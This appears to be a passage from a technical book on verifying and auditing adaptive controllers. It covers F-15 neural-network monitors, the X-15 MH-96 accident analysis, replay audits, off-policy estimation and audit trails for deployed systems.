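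Novelty detection is useful for neural networks because they can be unreliable on unfamiliar inputs. *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation* describes inputs that differ significantly from the training data as a potentially important source of errors. In *Monitoring techniques for an online neuro-adaptive controller*, Liu, Cukic and colleagues (2006) built novelty detection into a scheme for the F-15's first-generation network. They monitored the network's inputs, internal structure and outputs, and tested the scheme on simulated failures.

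Liu, Yerramalla and colleagues describe the detector in detail in *An Approach to V&V of Embedded Adaptive Systems*. It uses support vector data description, which in its simplest form finds the smallest sphere that contains all the healthy data and treats anything outside it as novel. A plain sphere is often too crude. For the two gains, the smallest circle is centred at (2, 2) and passes through the abnormal pair (3, 1), so it does not exclude that pair.

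The method therefore replaces ordinary distance with a measure of similarity:

K(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖²/s²)

This is 1 for identical points and close to 0 for points much further apart than s. With s = 1, the similarity between (3, 1) and the nearest healthy pair is only 0.14, while for (2.2, 2.0) it is 0.98. The detector accepts a new point z if

1 − 2Σα<sub>i</sub>K(z, x<sub>i</sub>) + Σα<sub>i</sub>α<sub>j</sub>K(x<sub>i</sub>, x<sub>j</sub>) ≤ R²

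where the x<sub>i</sub> are healthy points, R is the radius of the sphere and the weights α<sub>i</sub> add up to 1. Most of these weights are zero, so the detector needs to store only the points on the boundary.

Liu, Yerramalla and colleagues trained it on 40 seconds of simulated normal flight, or 800 points. Each point contained four sensor readings and the three errors the network was supposed to learn. They then simulated two failures, each five seconds into a ten-second run. In one, the left stabilator, half of the horizontal tail, jammed at 3 degrees. In the other, the right aileron, a control surface on the wing, lost half its area. The novelty measure rose after both failures, and rose more after the aileron damage.

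The paper gives no false-alarm rate. Forty seconds of data covers very little of what an aircraft normally does, so a detector trained on it would probably also flag harmless new data, such as data from an ordinary climb to a new altitude. It could also miss a fault that does harm while the data still look familiar.

A gust or a burst of sensor noise also produces novel data for a moment. Liu, Cukic and colleagues distinguish these transients from failures by how unusual the data are and how long they stay that way. The detector filters out transients before they reach the network, so the network doesn't learn a disturbance that is already over. But it takes time to tell whether a change will last. If the filter waits half a second before passing on data from a jammed stabilator, the network starts learning half a second late. The researchers therefore argue for monitoring on several time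 scales, so that the system can react to extreme changes immediately and judge smaller ones from a longer stretch of data.

### Watching the learning itself

Data can look normal while the learning goes wrong. A stability monitor checks the learner's internal state for signs that adaptation is diverging. It cannot compute the Lyapunov function used in the stability proof, so it calculates a similar quantity from observable values.

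The Dynamic Cell Structure network makes trouble fairly easy to detect, because it represents data by a set of units that move towards the points they receive. Suppose the nearest unit is at 2 when a failure moves the data to 5, a distance of 3. If the unit covers 20 percent of the remaining distance at each step, the distance falls to 2.4, then 1.92, and is below 0.1 after 16 steps. If it overshoots, moving 220 percent of the distance each time, the distance grows to 3.6, then 4.32. A monitor that plots this distance shows a spike followed by a decline when learning succeeds, and continued growth when it diverges.

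Liu, Yerramalla and colleagues built four monitors of this kind, each sensitive to a different aspect of the learning. None showed a large spike before the simulated stabilator failure. All four spiked at the failure, then fell close to zero within about 50 time steps, or 2.5 seconds. Recovery took longer after the aileron damage.

The spike makes these monitors hard to use as alarms, because it appears whenever the network has something important to learn. If the spike automatically stopped adaptation, it would do so just when the aircraft needed to adapt. The spike's duration is more informative. In *Stability monitoring and analysis of online learning neural networks*, Yerramalla (2005) derived a way to predict from the size of a disturbance how many learning cycles the network needs to become stable again. A monitor could wait that many cycles and raise an alarm only if the values were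 still high. Yerramalla also plotted the monitors' trade-off between missed faults and false alarms.

The four monitors can disagree, so their outputs also have to be reconciled. *Stability monitoring and analysis of learning in adaptive systems* (Yerramalla, Cukic and colleagues, 2006) combines them into a single degree of belief, using a version of Dempster–Shafer theory that averages the monitors before combining them. In this theory, a monitor can leave part of its belief unassigned. Suppose one monitor assigns 0.6 to "unstable" and leaves 0.4 unassigned, while another assigns 0.2 to "unstable" and 0.4 to "stable" and leaves 0.4 unassigned. The averages are 0.4 for unstable, 0.2 for stable and 0.4 unassigned. Combining this average with itself, as the rule requires for two monitors, gives about 0.57 for unstable, 0.24 for stable and 0.19 unassigned. A single figure is easier to act on,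 but the method assumes that the monitors provide separate evidence, and because all four are computed from the same network, the same data may make them all wrong.

Stability monitors suited only one of the network's two learning modes. In the incremental mode, which Liu, Cukic and colleagues call Type I, each cycle of the control loop supplied one new data point and the network trained on it immediately. They designed the monitors to be very sensitive to the rapid changes this causes. In Type II, the quasi-online mode, the data went through a buffer first. The researchers concluded that stability monitors would not be effective there, presumably because the monitors' values no longer followed individual data points.

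*Validating a neural network-based online adaptive system* (Yan Liu, 2005) uses a validity index for Type II learning, which measures how far to trust each output. It reports that the index effectively flagged regions where the network fitted poorly because of sparse data or insufficient learning.

Even a perfect stability monitor establishes only that the learning has settled. As the reactor showed, a gain can settle at the wrong value.

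### Error bars on the output

In *A Tool for Verification and Validation of Neural Network Based Adaptive Controllers*, Gupta and Schumann monitored the output of the second-generation F-15 network. Their tool calculates an error bar from the network's parameters and the history of its training data. If the errors follow a bell curve, the true value should lie within the bar 95 percent of the time.

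A network with one weight illustrates the principle. Its output is the weight times the input. If it has learned the weight from noisy examples, the standard deviation of the weight is

σ/√(Σφ²)

where σ is the noise in the examples and φ stands for their inputs. With σ = 1 and 100 examples with an input of 1, this is 0.1. For a new input of 1, the 95 percent bar is therefore about 0.2 either side of the output, but for an input of 10 it is about 2. The bar is wide where the new input asks for more than the data can support. The sum of squared inputs is also what persistent excitation requires to keep growing, so poor excitation appears directly as a wide bar.

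Gupta and Schumann show three simulated runs. In normal flight, the bar widened when the pilot gave a command and narrowed again as the network adapted. In the other two runs, a control surface jammed, at a different angle each time, and the bar became much wider. One of these failures brought the aircraft close to its stability limit, and the network's output oscillated widely.

Three runs are too few to establish a false-alarm rate or choose an alarm threshold. The error bar can also mislead after a sudden failure. The network may have learned very precisely how the aircraft behaved before the failure, and the calculation will keep treating the old data as evidence until enough new data arrive, which would produce a narrow bar around a wrong value. A novelty detector may catch the failure in the meantime, so there is good reason to run both.

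### What the flights showed

The evidence for the novelty detector, stability monitors and error bars described above comes from simulation. The flight tests used the second-generation networks with the fixed and floating limits. In those tests, the flight computer created artificial failures on command, but the aircraft, sensors and pilots were real.

One type of failure made the aircraft less stable in pitch by changing how the canards responded to the angle of attack. A canard multiplier of 1 was normal, and lower values were worse. Bosworth used measurements from the flights to calculate how far the strength of the pitch control loop could fall before the aircraft became unstable:

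| Canard multiplier | Permissible fall without adaptation | Permissible fall with adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 46% | 52% |
| −1.0 | 30% | 53% |
| −1.25 | 25% | 41% |
| −1.5 | 18% | 44% |
| −1.75 | 7% | Not flown |

Adaptation therefore preserved most of the safety margin as the failure grew worse. But the weights did not settle, especially with larger failures. When the pilot repeated a manoeuvre, moving the stick back and forth at increasing speed, the weights kept changing and WQ1 reached its limit. The loop became stronger and the aircraft followed its reference model more closely, but the opposite margin, which limits how far the loop's strength can rise, shrank. Bosworth warns that continued adaptation could eventually have set off vibrations in the aircraft's structure.

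An alarm based on tracking error would have missed this, because the error was shrinking. The adaptation law did not measure the margin either, so it would have responded only after oscillations began. The recorded weights provided the best available warning because engineers could use them to recalculate the margin at different times.

In the other type of failure, the left stabilator jammed. Bomben, Smolka and colleagues report in *Development and Flight Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control System* how two test pilots rated the aircraft in 2006 while flying in formation and tracking a target. On the scale they used, 1 is the best rating and anything below 4 counts as good handling. Adaptation did not consistently improve handling. With adaptation on in formation flight, one pilot rated precise roll control at 7 for two of the three stabilator positions because the aircraft tended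 to oscillate when he made corrections. The other pilot did not have this problem. During one flight he noticed that handling improved after about 30 seconds, and the logged weights changed significantly at about the same time.

The pilots were adapting too, so it is difficult to tell how much of any difference came from the software. One pilot rated the same failure, without the network, at 6 for large corrections on one flight and at 3 on a later one.

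In *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project*, Bosworth and Williams-Hayes used the recorded weights to trace the cause of the roll oscillation. They put the final values from the flight into a mathematical model of the aircraft and changed them one at a time. The main contributor was WQ4, which fed a roll signal into the pitch command. Changing it from 0.33 to zero restored a normal roll response, but the aircraft then pitched more when the pilot commanded a roll. Changing a weight in the roll network, WP1, from −0.15 to its limit of −0.50 also restored the response, with no apparent drawback.

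The roll errors stayed inside the dead zone even during the oscillation, so the adaptation law treated them as zero and had not made this change. The engineers had set the dead zones 20 percent above the errors they saw in moderately aggressive simulated flying. A monitor that receives its data after the dead zone would also miss these errors, so it should read the unfiltered error.

Bomben and colleagues report that the floating limiter did not disengage the system during normal flying, but did so a few times when the pilots flew aggressively. Engineers on the ground also watched the weights on live charts. The project team had wanted an onboard monitor to predict the loads on the airframe, but the model needed more memory than the flight computer had. Bomben and colleagues later concluded that the model would not have been accurate enough anyway.

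### Freezing, restoring and handing over

The quickest response to an alarm is to freeze adaptation, which stops a runaway adaptation law from making things worse. But the frozen values may be inadequate. Suppose the reactor is 1 degree too hot, the controller's gain is rising from 0, and the matching gain is 2. If an alarm freezes the gain at 0.8, the controller is too weak to stabilize the reactor, and the deviation doubles about every 3.5 seconds. Without the alarm, the gain would have risen to 2.41 and the temperature would have returned to normal. Freezing is safest when the current values have already proved adequate.

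An operator can instead restore an earlier set of parameters, but this undoes useful updates as well as bad ones. If the reactor's constant *a* rises from 1 to 3 and the gain adapts to 4, restoring the old gain of 2.41, which suited *a* = 1, makes the reactor unstable again.

It is also hard to choose which set to restore, because a slow fault may have affected several saved copies before the alarm. The last time the cumulative sum was at zero is a reasonable estimate of when the change began, so the operator should choose a copy saved before then.

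Handing over to the fixed, tested fallback controller avoids both problems, but the handover itself can be dangerous. If the adaptive controller is commanding 10 degrees of rudder and the fallback calculates 4, the rudder moves abruptly at the handover. Engineers can blend the two commands over a second or so, but a faulty controller then keeps some influence until the blend is complete. On the F-15, the pilots required that no disengagement change the acceleration by more than 0.5 g sideways or 2 g vertically. The team practised disengagements in steep turns and rolls before the evaluation flights, and Bomben and colleagues describe all the resulting transients as benign.

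Those tests were easier than a real emergency in one respect, because the fallback controller took over a healthy aircraft. The F-15 monitor described in *Addressing Control Research Issues Leading to Piloted Simulations* (Napolitano, Perhinschi and colleagues, 2004) had separate modes for the conventional controller, the research controller, and the research controller with a simulated failure. Switching from the failure mode back to the conventional controller also turned off the failure. After real damage, an alarm would replace the research controller, which was designed for that situation, with a conventional controller that may be unable to fly the damaged aircraft.

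A monitor also needs rules for switching back. In the scheme by Napolitano and colleagues, the aircraft had to fly normally under the research controller before it could go from the conventional controller to a simulated failure. The monitor also checked conditions such as sensor faults, fuel level, tracking errors and excessive movement of the control surfaces. Without such rules, a system near a threshold may switch back and forth, causing a new disturbance each time.

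### Limiting adaptation in advance

Engineers can reduce their dependence on alarms by restricting what adaptation can do. In the early version of the Space Launch System's controller, for example, the multiplier k on the conventional command had to stay between 0.5 and 2.0. Engineers can therefore check before launch whether the conventional controller is stable at half strength, at double strength and at points in between. If it is stable throughout the range, no error in the adaptation law can produce a constant gain that makes the rocket unstable. Rapid changes in gain within the range still need separate tests.

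The law's last term also adds protection by drawing k back towards 1. If the signals y<sub>e</sub> and y<sub>s</sub> are steady and k stays within its limits, k settles at 1 + K<sub>e</sub>y<sub>e</sub> − K<sub>s</sub>y<sub>s</sub>. When both signals disappear, k returns to 1, so a brief disturbance leaves no lasting change. The reactor's gain and the F-15's weights, by contrast, kept the effect of past disturbances.

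Limiting a parameter narrows the range of problems that the controller can solve. If the rocket needed three times its normal response, a multiplier with a limit of 2.0 could not provide it. The F-15 may have run into this restriction in flight. WQ1 generally reached its limit during the formation flights with a jammed stabilator, and Bosworth and Williams-Hayes suggest that a higher limit might have improved pitch control. When a parameter cannot leave its range, the useful alarm is one that triggers if the parameter stays at its limit too long.

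## Finding the cause of a failure from the record

An alarm goes off when a value crosses a limit, but the trouble may have started much earlier. Investigators work backwards from the alarm or accident to the first departure from normal. They then replay the commands from that point with one element of the calculation changed, and compare the result with what happened.

The leak in the reactor's adaptation law led to a sudden surge in temperature. The temperature log looks normal until the surge. In a healthy run, the gain settles at 2.41. The first departure in this run was that the gain began to fall soon after its peak, minutes before the surge.

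The investigators next recompute each command from the recorded temperatures and gains. If a command doesn't match, the log may be incomplete or the controller may have been running different code, and they have to settle that first. If every command matches, the controller did what its code and settings specified. The investigators then set only the leak to zero and run a model of the reactor from the recorded starting state. The gain stays at 2.41 and the surge disappears. As a check, they can remove something that should make no difference, such as an upper limit the gain never reached. If the result changes, the model or the replay software has an error.

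The order of entries in a log can mislead even when all the clocks are synchronized. A filter that averages a sensor's readings over two seconds delays them by about one second. If the controller uses the raw readings and the log contains the filtered ones, the gain may appear to change before the disturbance that caused it.

### Cause, response or bystander

A parameter that changed before a failure did not necessarily cause it. For example, a reactor's log might show a rising gain followed by a dangerous temperature. Sensor noise may have raised the gain until every correction overshot and the temperature began to oscillate, in which case the gain caused the failure. Or the reaction may have started to release more heat, so that the gain rose in response and delayed an overheating that the cooling system was too weak to prevent. Or a failing power supply may have raised the gain by adding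 noise to the sensor and overheated the reactor by stopping the cooling pump, in which case the gain had no effect on the failure.

Investigators can distinguish three possible causes of the failure by rerunning a model of the reactor with the gain held at its earlier value. If noise was raising the gain, the failure disappears in the rerun. If the reaction was releasing more heat, the failure happens sooner, and if the pump stopped, it happens at about the same time. The gain trace may look much the same in all three cases, so investigators also need records of the sensor noise, the cooling command and the pump.

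A parameter can also respond to one fault and cause the next. This happened in the X-15, a rocket-powered research aircraft that NASA and the US Air Force flew from 1959 to 1968. On 15 November 1967, the third aircraft, X-15-3, broke up, killing its pilot, Major Michael Adams. Dennehy, Orr and colleagues (2014) call it the only aerospace accident to kill the crew of a vehicle with an adaptive flight control system, in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident*.

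### How the MH-96 set its gains

X-15-3 was the only one of the three X-15s with the MH-96, an adaptive control system made by Honeywell. A bomber released the aircraft at about 45,000 feet, and the aircraft's rocket engine could then take it above 350,000 feet, where the air is too thin for the control surfaces to work. The surfaces rapidly became effective again during descent, so a gain that suited high altitude could be far too strong lower down.

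NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) describes the design of the MH-96. The controller compared the aircraft's rate of rotation with the rate the pilot had asked for, multiplied the difference by a gain, and moved the control surfaces accordingly. It raised the gain until the aircraft was on the verge of instability and the controls began to oscillate slightly, rather than calculating the best gain from speed and altitude. It then adjusted the gain to keep the oscillation below a preset level. The gain at which oscillation begins is called the critical gain.

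Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15 Program* (2008), write the signal that drove the gain as

y = |G<sub>f</sub>δ| − k<sub>set</sub>

Here δ is the controller's output, G<sub>f</sub> is a filter that passes only the frequencies at which instability was expected, and k<sub>set</sub> is the largest acceptable oscillation. If k<sub>set</sub> is 0.5 and the filtered output is 0.3, y is −0.2 and the gain rises. If the filtered output is 0.8, y is 0.3 and the gain falls.

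The gain therefore depended on anything that resembled an oscillation. NASA found that the pilot's stick movements, turbulence, structural vibration and electrical noise often pushed it below the critical value. These drops also affected the reaction controls, small rockets that turned the aircraft at high altitude, because the system used the gain to determine when to engage them. During development, a sharp stick movement could lower the gain enough to switch the rockets off for a moment, so the engineers changed the engagement rule to allow for such dips. On one flight, electrical noise still made the automatic rocket control so poor that the pilot switched to manual.

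The gain could also be too high. At high altitude the surfaces had almost no effect, so the gain rose to its maximum. It should have fallen during the descent, but the mechanical linkage had some play, and the system sensed no oscillation until a disturbance was large enough to take up the play. Large, slow signals could cause a similar problem by saturating the electronics, so that the part of the system that adjusted the gain could not detect the oscillation. On two flights, the aircraft briefly became uncontrollable in roll because the same tail surfaces controlled pitch and roll, and the pitch axis was using all of their movement.

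Pilots seldom noticed any of this. They rated the aircraft's handling about as highly as the other two X-15s', and more highly at low air pressure. They also usually did not notice when electronic components broke, partly because the adaptive gain made up for the loss. A change in the gain could therefore be evidence of a fault that the pilot had not noticed.

### The last flight

NASA's instruments recorded the gains along with the pilot's control movements, the positions of the surfaces and their actuators, the aircraft's motion and the pressure in the reaction rockets. In *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, Barshi, Statler and Orr plot the gains from the last flight and give this sequence:

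| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:30:07 | The aircraft is released at 45,000 feet with all systems normal |
| 10:31:07 | At about 90,000 feet, an experiment's motor starts arcing, which disturbs the electrical system and puts noise into all the telemetry |
| 10:31:28 | Adams reports warning lights for the flight data computer and instruments |
| 10:31:40 | He begins a planned rocking of the wings, which goes too far, and the nose starts drifting to the right |
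| 10:32:26 | He reports that the pitch and roll dampers have disengaged |
| 10:32:51 | The flight controller reports that he is over the top at about 261,000 feet |
| 10:33:05 | He switches to manual control of the reaction rockets |
| 10:33:53 | The electrical disturbance ends |
| 10:34:01 | He reports a spin |
| 10:34:30 | The aircraft comes out of the spin into a 45-degree inverted dive |
| 10:34:37 | The control surfaces start swinging between their limits at their maximum speed of 26 degrees a second |
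| 10:34:54 | The aircraft begins to break up |

The first abnormal event was the electrical disturbance, three and a half minutes before the surfaces began to swing. The motor drove a wingtip probe that had flown before, but never at high altitude. NASA's Engineering and Safety Center explains that the probe contained a high-voltage part that arced in thin air. Nobody had tested it for those conditions because the experiment was not considered flight-critical.

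The disturbance also damaged the evidence by making the telemetry noisy until eight seconds before Adams reported the spin, though the noise was itself a warning. From 10:31:07, the altitude and speed in the telemetry disagreed with the radar, and a controller noticed. During the wing-rocking manoeuvre, another reported that the actuators were moving more than usual. Yet at 10:33:25, the flight controller told Adams that he was a little high but in "real good shape". Barshi and colleagues conclude that ground control could very likely have saved the flight by aborting the mission when the malfunctions were clear.

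The written plan did not make that decision easy. Under a transcribed *X-15 Flight Request* from when the mission was still scheduled for 31 October, the pilot was to change a display setting and "proceed as planned" if the inertial system failed. If a damper failed after engine shutdown, only the re-entry angle was to change.

The ground controllers had no live display of the aircraft's heading, so they could not see the nose drifting away from the direction of flight. According to Popular Science's *In a Fight Between a Pilot and his Aircraft*, the accident board recommended such a display, along with medical screening of future X-15 pilots for vertigo. Barshi and colleagues consider it speculation that Adams was disoriented. They give more weight to the explanation that he misread an attitude instrument with two modes. His control movements suggest he was reading it as if it were in the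 other mode, and he didn't correct the yaw.

### What made the controls oscillate

For decades, the usual explanation was that the adaptive system had not worked properly. The Aviationist's *That Time an X-15 Rocket Plane Entered Hypersonic Spin at Mach 5* (2017) still says that it made the aircraft oscillate until aerodynamic forces broke it apart. NASA's 1971 report gives a more detailed version, grouping the last flight with the earlier incidents in which the actuators reached their maximum speed. In those incidents, large signals made the system adjust the gain incorrectly, the gain passed its critical value, and an oscillation grew until it sustained itself. On the last flight, the loss of damping let the violent motions remaining from the spin continue until they exceeded the strength of the structure.

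Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky (2010), in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited*, examined how the interaction between the controller and the aircraft might have led to the crash. They had no flight recordings of the accident, so they reconstructed the events mainly from the radio transcript. They simulated the aircraft and its MH-96 controller, and represented the electrical disturbance as a sudden 80 percent loss of effectiveness in the right tail surface. The simulated aircraft drifted in heading by about 15 degrees, left its planned path and entered a spin, and the adaptive gain went into a repeating oscillation. They concluded that the gains, although adaptive, could not compensate for the change in the aircraft. When they replaced the MH-96 with a modern adaptive controller, the simulated aircraft completed the flight.

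The simulation shows that this kind of fault could produce a similar crash, but not that it caused the actual one. The actual disturbance affected the electronics and ended before the spin, whereas the simulated loss was permanent. The simulated wing-rocking was not excessive, and the simulated aircraft never recovered from the spin. The new controller also differed from the MH-96 in many ways. It had additional measurements, a different set of basic gains and explicit information about how far the surfaces could move, so its success does not show which feature of the MH-96 was at fault.

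The 2008 paper also describes no limit on how fast the actuators could move the surfaces, only on how far (30 degrees either way). The real surfaces were moving at their maximum speed throughout the final oscillation.

*The X-15 3-65 Accident* (Orr, Statler and Barshi, 2014), a later NASA-sponsored review, used reconstructed flight data together with analysis and simulation of the MH-96, and reached a different conclusion. It attributes the oscillation to the filters that protected the structure from vibration and to the limit on the actuators' speed, rather than to the dynamics of adaptation.

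Shortly before the first flight with the MH-96, engineers found that a control system could make the tail surfaces vibrate at their natural frequency, so they added a filter to block that frequency. According to NASA's 1971 report, the filter delayed the control signal, which caused a new oscillation. The engineers lowered the range of permitted gains and then accepted a compromise.

The speed limit of 26 degrees a second adds a delay that depends on the size of the movement. If the command swings 2 degrees either side of centre once a second, the surface needs a top speed of about 13 degrees a second and can follow. If the command swings 13 degrees either side at the same rate, the surface would need about 82 degrees a second. Held to 26, it travels only 6.5 degrees either side and runs a sixth of a second late. A loop that damps small movements may therefore amplify large ones, because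 each correction arrives too late. The surface's reduced travel weakens the loop, which helps, but a very high gain can offset this weakening.

Engineers call this calculation describing-function analysis. They treat the oscillation as a sine wave and work out how much a component shrinks and delays it at each size and frequency. The oscillation sustains itself if the signal has the same size and timing after going round the loop. The gain doesn't have to change for this to happen, so a fixed gain of the same strength could have produced the same result. Marino and Sodja (2026), in *Nonlinear effects of actuator rate and acceleration limits on closed-loop systems*, use the method to study how such limits can destabilise a control loop.

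The gain trace alone could not distinguish the two explanations, because both are consistent with a high gain before the oscillation. The describing-function analysis could distinguish them because it held the gain constant. The recorded speed of the surfaces supported the result, as did the actuator traces from earlier flights, which have the sawtooth shape of a part moving at its maximum speed. Orr told NASA's Engineering and Safety Center that designers who relied only on simulation might have missed this case. That is plausible, since small disturbances would die out in a simulation.

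The review's conclusion explains only how the oscillation could persist at a high gain, and the adaptive system was also responsible for choosing the gain. If it had lowered the gain in time, the oscillation might never have started. It is therefore reasonable to say that the adaptive design contributed to the accident even though adaptation did not drive the oscillation.

Barshi and colleagues similarly attribute the destruction of the aircraft to loads from the oscillation, which they say the control system induced. They fault the MH-96 for its known tendency to oscillate at or near maximum gain and for a gain design that let a failure in the system interfere with the pilot's control. They also find that Adams forgot to disengage the MH-96 when he switched to manual control, and that disengaging it would probably have prevented the oscillation.

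Later designers have addressed both problems. The Space Launch System's controller keeps its gains within narrow limits. *Adaptive Flight Control in the Presence of Limits on Magnitude and Rate* (2019) presents an adaptive controller whose stability guarantee still holds when the actuators have hard limits on their range and speed.

### Replaying commands with one rule switched off

The X-15 investigators had to reconstruct much of their evidence. *Phase-Conditioned Action Contracts for Auditable Microsurgical Control* (You, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller designed from the start to keep a record. The controller guides a simulated needle through the wall of an eye to a point beneath the retina. A neural network proposes a movement, and fixed rules for the current stage of the procedure then modify it. The rules let the needle move and turn in any direction while it is being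 aimed, but once it is lined up, it may move only along the line of aim.

At each step, the trace stores the observation, the stage, the network's proposal, each modified version, the final command and the rules' settings. To audit a run, a separate program starts from the recorded observation and recomputes the whole chain with the saved network. It uses the stored intermediate values only for comparison, so it cannot hide an error at one stage by copying the recorded value into the next. The program reproduced all 96,350 commands from 500 simulated procedures with no numerical error.

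It then repeated selected steps with one rule switched off. The researchers had stated in advance which way each command should move:

| Rule | Effect of switching it off for one step |
|---|---|
| Slow down near the target | Forward output rises by 0.003 |
| Limit the speed of insertion | Forward output rises by 0.279 |
| Keep advancing during entry | Forward output falls by 0.697 |
| Stay on the chosen line | Sideways or turning outputs of up to 0.010 return |
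| Stop in the last 35 micrometres | Needle advances another 0.341 micrometres |

The first four effects are on the controller's internal scale. Switching off a rule moved the command in the predicted direction in all 1,996 cases where the rule was affecting it. In 3,139 further cases, the rule was inactive or irrelevant, and switching it off changed nothing. These null cases show that the replay did not alter commands by accident.

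You et al. also tested how much of the record an investigator needs. They inserted 2,496 artificial faults into traces, each violating one rule. The outcome of the procedure alone was never enough to identify the faulty stage, while the final command was enough in 44.2 percent of cases and the full trace in every case. They chose the faults to match the rules that the trace covers, so the perfect score is little evidence of how well the trace would identify unexpected software errors.

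This controller is also easier to audit than an adaptive one because its weights stay fixed during use, so investigators can test every step with one saved network. To run the same test on the F-15's learning networks, they would need the weights used at each step and would have to decide whether to switch a rule off in the control formula, the adaptation law or both.

### Why one step does not give the rest of the run

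A single-step replay holds the observation fixed, but in a real run a different command would have changed the next observation and everything after it.

For example, switching off the surgical rule that stops the needle near its target adds 0.341 micrometres to the needle's advance in one step. If this happened at each of 100 steps, the needle would advance about 34 micrometres further, almost the whole width of the protected zone. But the network would receive a new depth after each step and might propose more or less movement. You et al. therefore say that their audit does not estimate the effect of disabling a rule for a whole procedure.

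One study tested a trained network in complete simulated procedures, with and without the stage-dependent rules and the formula that turns the network's output into movement. The network completed 90.47 percent of procedures with them and 12.27 percent without them. Because the experiment changed several elements together, it measures only their combined effect.

An adaptive controller adds another complication, because a change may have no effect on the current command but a large effect later. In the reactor with the leak, the temperature was almost exactly on target for most of the time before the surge, so the command was close to zero whatever the gain. The leak lowered the gain by only about 0.002 in a tenth of a second, but these reductions added up over minutes and caused the surge. An investigator who switched the leak off for one step would find no change in the command and might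 conclude that the leak was harmless.

Working out the later course of events therefore requires a model of the plant, and the answer can be no better than that model. On Artemis I, the engineers' models left out friction in the engine bearings and so underestimated the roll activity. People are even harder to model. Dydek and colleagues' simulated X-15 never came out of its spin. They suggest that the real aircraft came out because its pilot, Adams, used recovery techniques beyond the scope of their controller.

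### Estimating the results of choices not made

Some learning systems explore by choosing actions at random. If the log contains the probability of each choice, investigators can estimate how another rule would have performed without a model of the plant. The method looks for records in which the new rule would have chosen the same action as the old one. It gives more weight to choices that were unlikely, since they stand in for the many occasions when the system chose something else:

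estimate = average of r · 1[new action = logged action] / p

Here r is the reward that followed, p is the probability with which the system chose the logged action, and the bracketed term is 1 if the actions match and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a controller chooses a low or high cooling setting for each batch of a product and receives a score from 0 to 10. Investigators want to know how a different rule would have done:

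| Record | Logged action | p | Score | New rule's action | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Low | 0.8 | 4 | Low | 4 / 0.8 = 5 |
| 2 | Low | 0.8 | 6 | High | 0 |
| 3 | High | 0.5 | 3 | High | 3 / 0.5 = 6 |
| 4 | Low | 0.5 | 5 | High | 0 |
| 5 | High | 0.1 | 7 | High | 7 / 0.1 = 70 |

The contributions add up to 81, so the estimate is 81 / 5 = 16.2, which is impossible on a scale that ends at 10. The fifth record contributes 70 of the 81. If the controller had chosen the low setting for that batch, as it would nine times out of ten, that record would have contributed zero and the estimate would have been 2.2.

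The method is still right on average. With a score of 7 and a probability of 0.1, the fifth record contributes 70 one time in ten and nothing otherwise, which averages 7. The problem is the spread. For a fixed score, the variance of one contribution is

r²(1 − p) / p

For a score of 7, the variance is 49 when the action's probability p is 0.5, 441 when p is 0.1 and 4,851 when p is 0.01. A rare action therefore needs far more records for an equally reliable estimate. Dividing the weighted total by the sum of the weights, instead of by the number of records, helps control the spread. The three matching records have weights of 1.25, 2 and 10, so the estimate is 81 / 13.25, or about 6.1. An estimate calculated this way always stays within the range of the scores, but it is slightly biased in small samples.

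An investigator who weights records by the inverse of each action's probability must use the probabilities in force when the actions were chosen. Suppose a system has five actions and picks one at random half the time. Each action other than the one it rates highest then has a probability of 0.1. If the system later explores only a tenth of the time, that probability falls to 0.02. Applying the later setting to the earlier records would give those actions five times too much weight. The investigator therefore needs the history of the exploration probability, which is a control variable, to calculate the weights as well as to explain the failure.

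The formula also assumes that each choice affects only its own score. If choices affect later conditions, the investigator has to compare whole sequences and multiply their probabilities. If a sequence has ten choices, each with a probability of 0.5, a matching sequence gets a weight of 1,024, and most sequences will not match. The method cannot evaluate an action the old system never took. It would have been no use for the X-15, because the MH-96 did not choose its gains at random.

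### Searching a stored history

A long record may contain many episodes like the one under investigation, and comparing them can suggest causes to test. Parra-Ullauri and colleagues (2022) developed a system for this in *Event-driven temporal models for explanations – ETeMoX*. It stores a reinforcement learner's decisions and the measurements around them as a model that changes over time. A developer can then ask how one measurement evolved, how two are related, or when a particular situation occurred. The researchers applied the system to a mobile-communications problem with three learning algorithms.

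For the batch controller, an investigator might search the log for every period when the exploration probability stayed above 0.2 and the score fell for ten batches in a row. If the search finds 40 such periods, the investigator should also count how often the score fell when exploration was low. Even a clear difference would not prove that exploration lowered the score, because the controller may explore more when conditions are already bad. Holding the exploration probability fixed in a simulation would test whether exploration lowers the score.

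The system can also save space by keeping only the events that match patterns chosen in advance, which makes searches faster too. But if the filter keeps only periods of falling scores, the investigator has no ordinary periods to compare them with, a common problem with event-triggered logs. Storing a random sample of ordinary periods as well would allow that comparison and take little extra space.

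## How regulators and auditors can use the record

An outside auditor who finds an odd gain in an old log may have nobody to ask what it should have been. *Audits for Trust* (Fernsel, Kalff and Simbeck) divides auditability into claims about a system, evidence for or against them, and a means for auditors to check the claims against the evidence. A parameter trace is evidence but contains no claim, so an auditor can't judge whether a gain of 5.01 is right until someone has stated which values are acceptable.

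To make the trace usable as audit evidence, the operator must write down a permitted range before the run and give reasons for its limits. It must also name a person responsible for changes to the range, the adaptation law and any parameter set by hand, and record approvals and exceptions as they are made. Someone independent needs access to the whole log, since an operator who chooses the extracts can leave out unfavorable ones.

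Fernsel and colleagues tried their framework on Moodle, an open-source learning platform with a system that predicts which students will drop out of a course. They collected seven claims about the system, including that its predictions are good enough for everyday use and that it works equally well for students whatever their location or finances. Only three of the seven were effectively auditable. For example, the learning rate is in neither the documentation nor the logs. An auditor has to look for it in the source code, which would not work if the system adapted the rate itself.

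### Putting approvals in the log

Engineers' logs rarely include the decisions of managers and safety committees. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes keeping these decisions and technical events in one chronological record. The record has entries for approvals, for waivers that permit a departure from normal controls for a limited time or purpose, and for attestations, such as a statement that an evaluation is complete. Each entry gives the person responsible, the reason, the systems it covers, any conditions and the supporting documents.

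The main example is a bank whose chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage. Months later, investigators need to know which model version was live, which prompt template it used, what settings controlled the length and variety of its answers, and who approved its release to that group of customers. Like a controller's gains, these settings change the system's behaviour without changing the model's weights. In many organisations, this information is scattered across configuration files, experiment records and emails.

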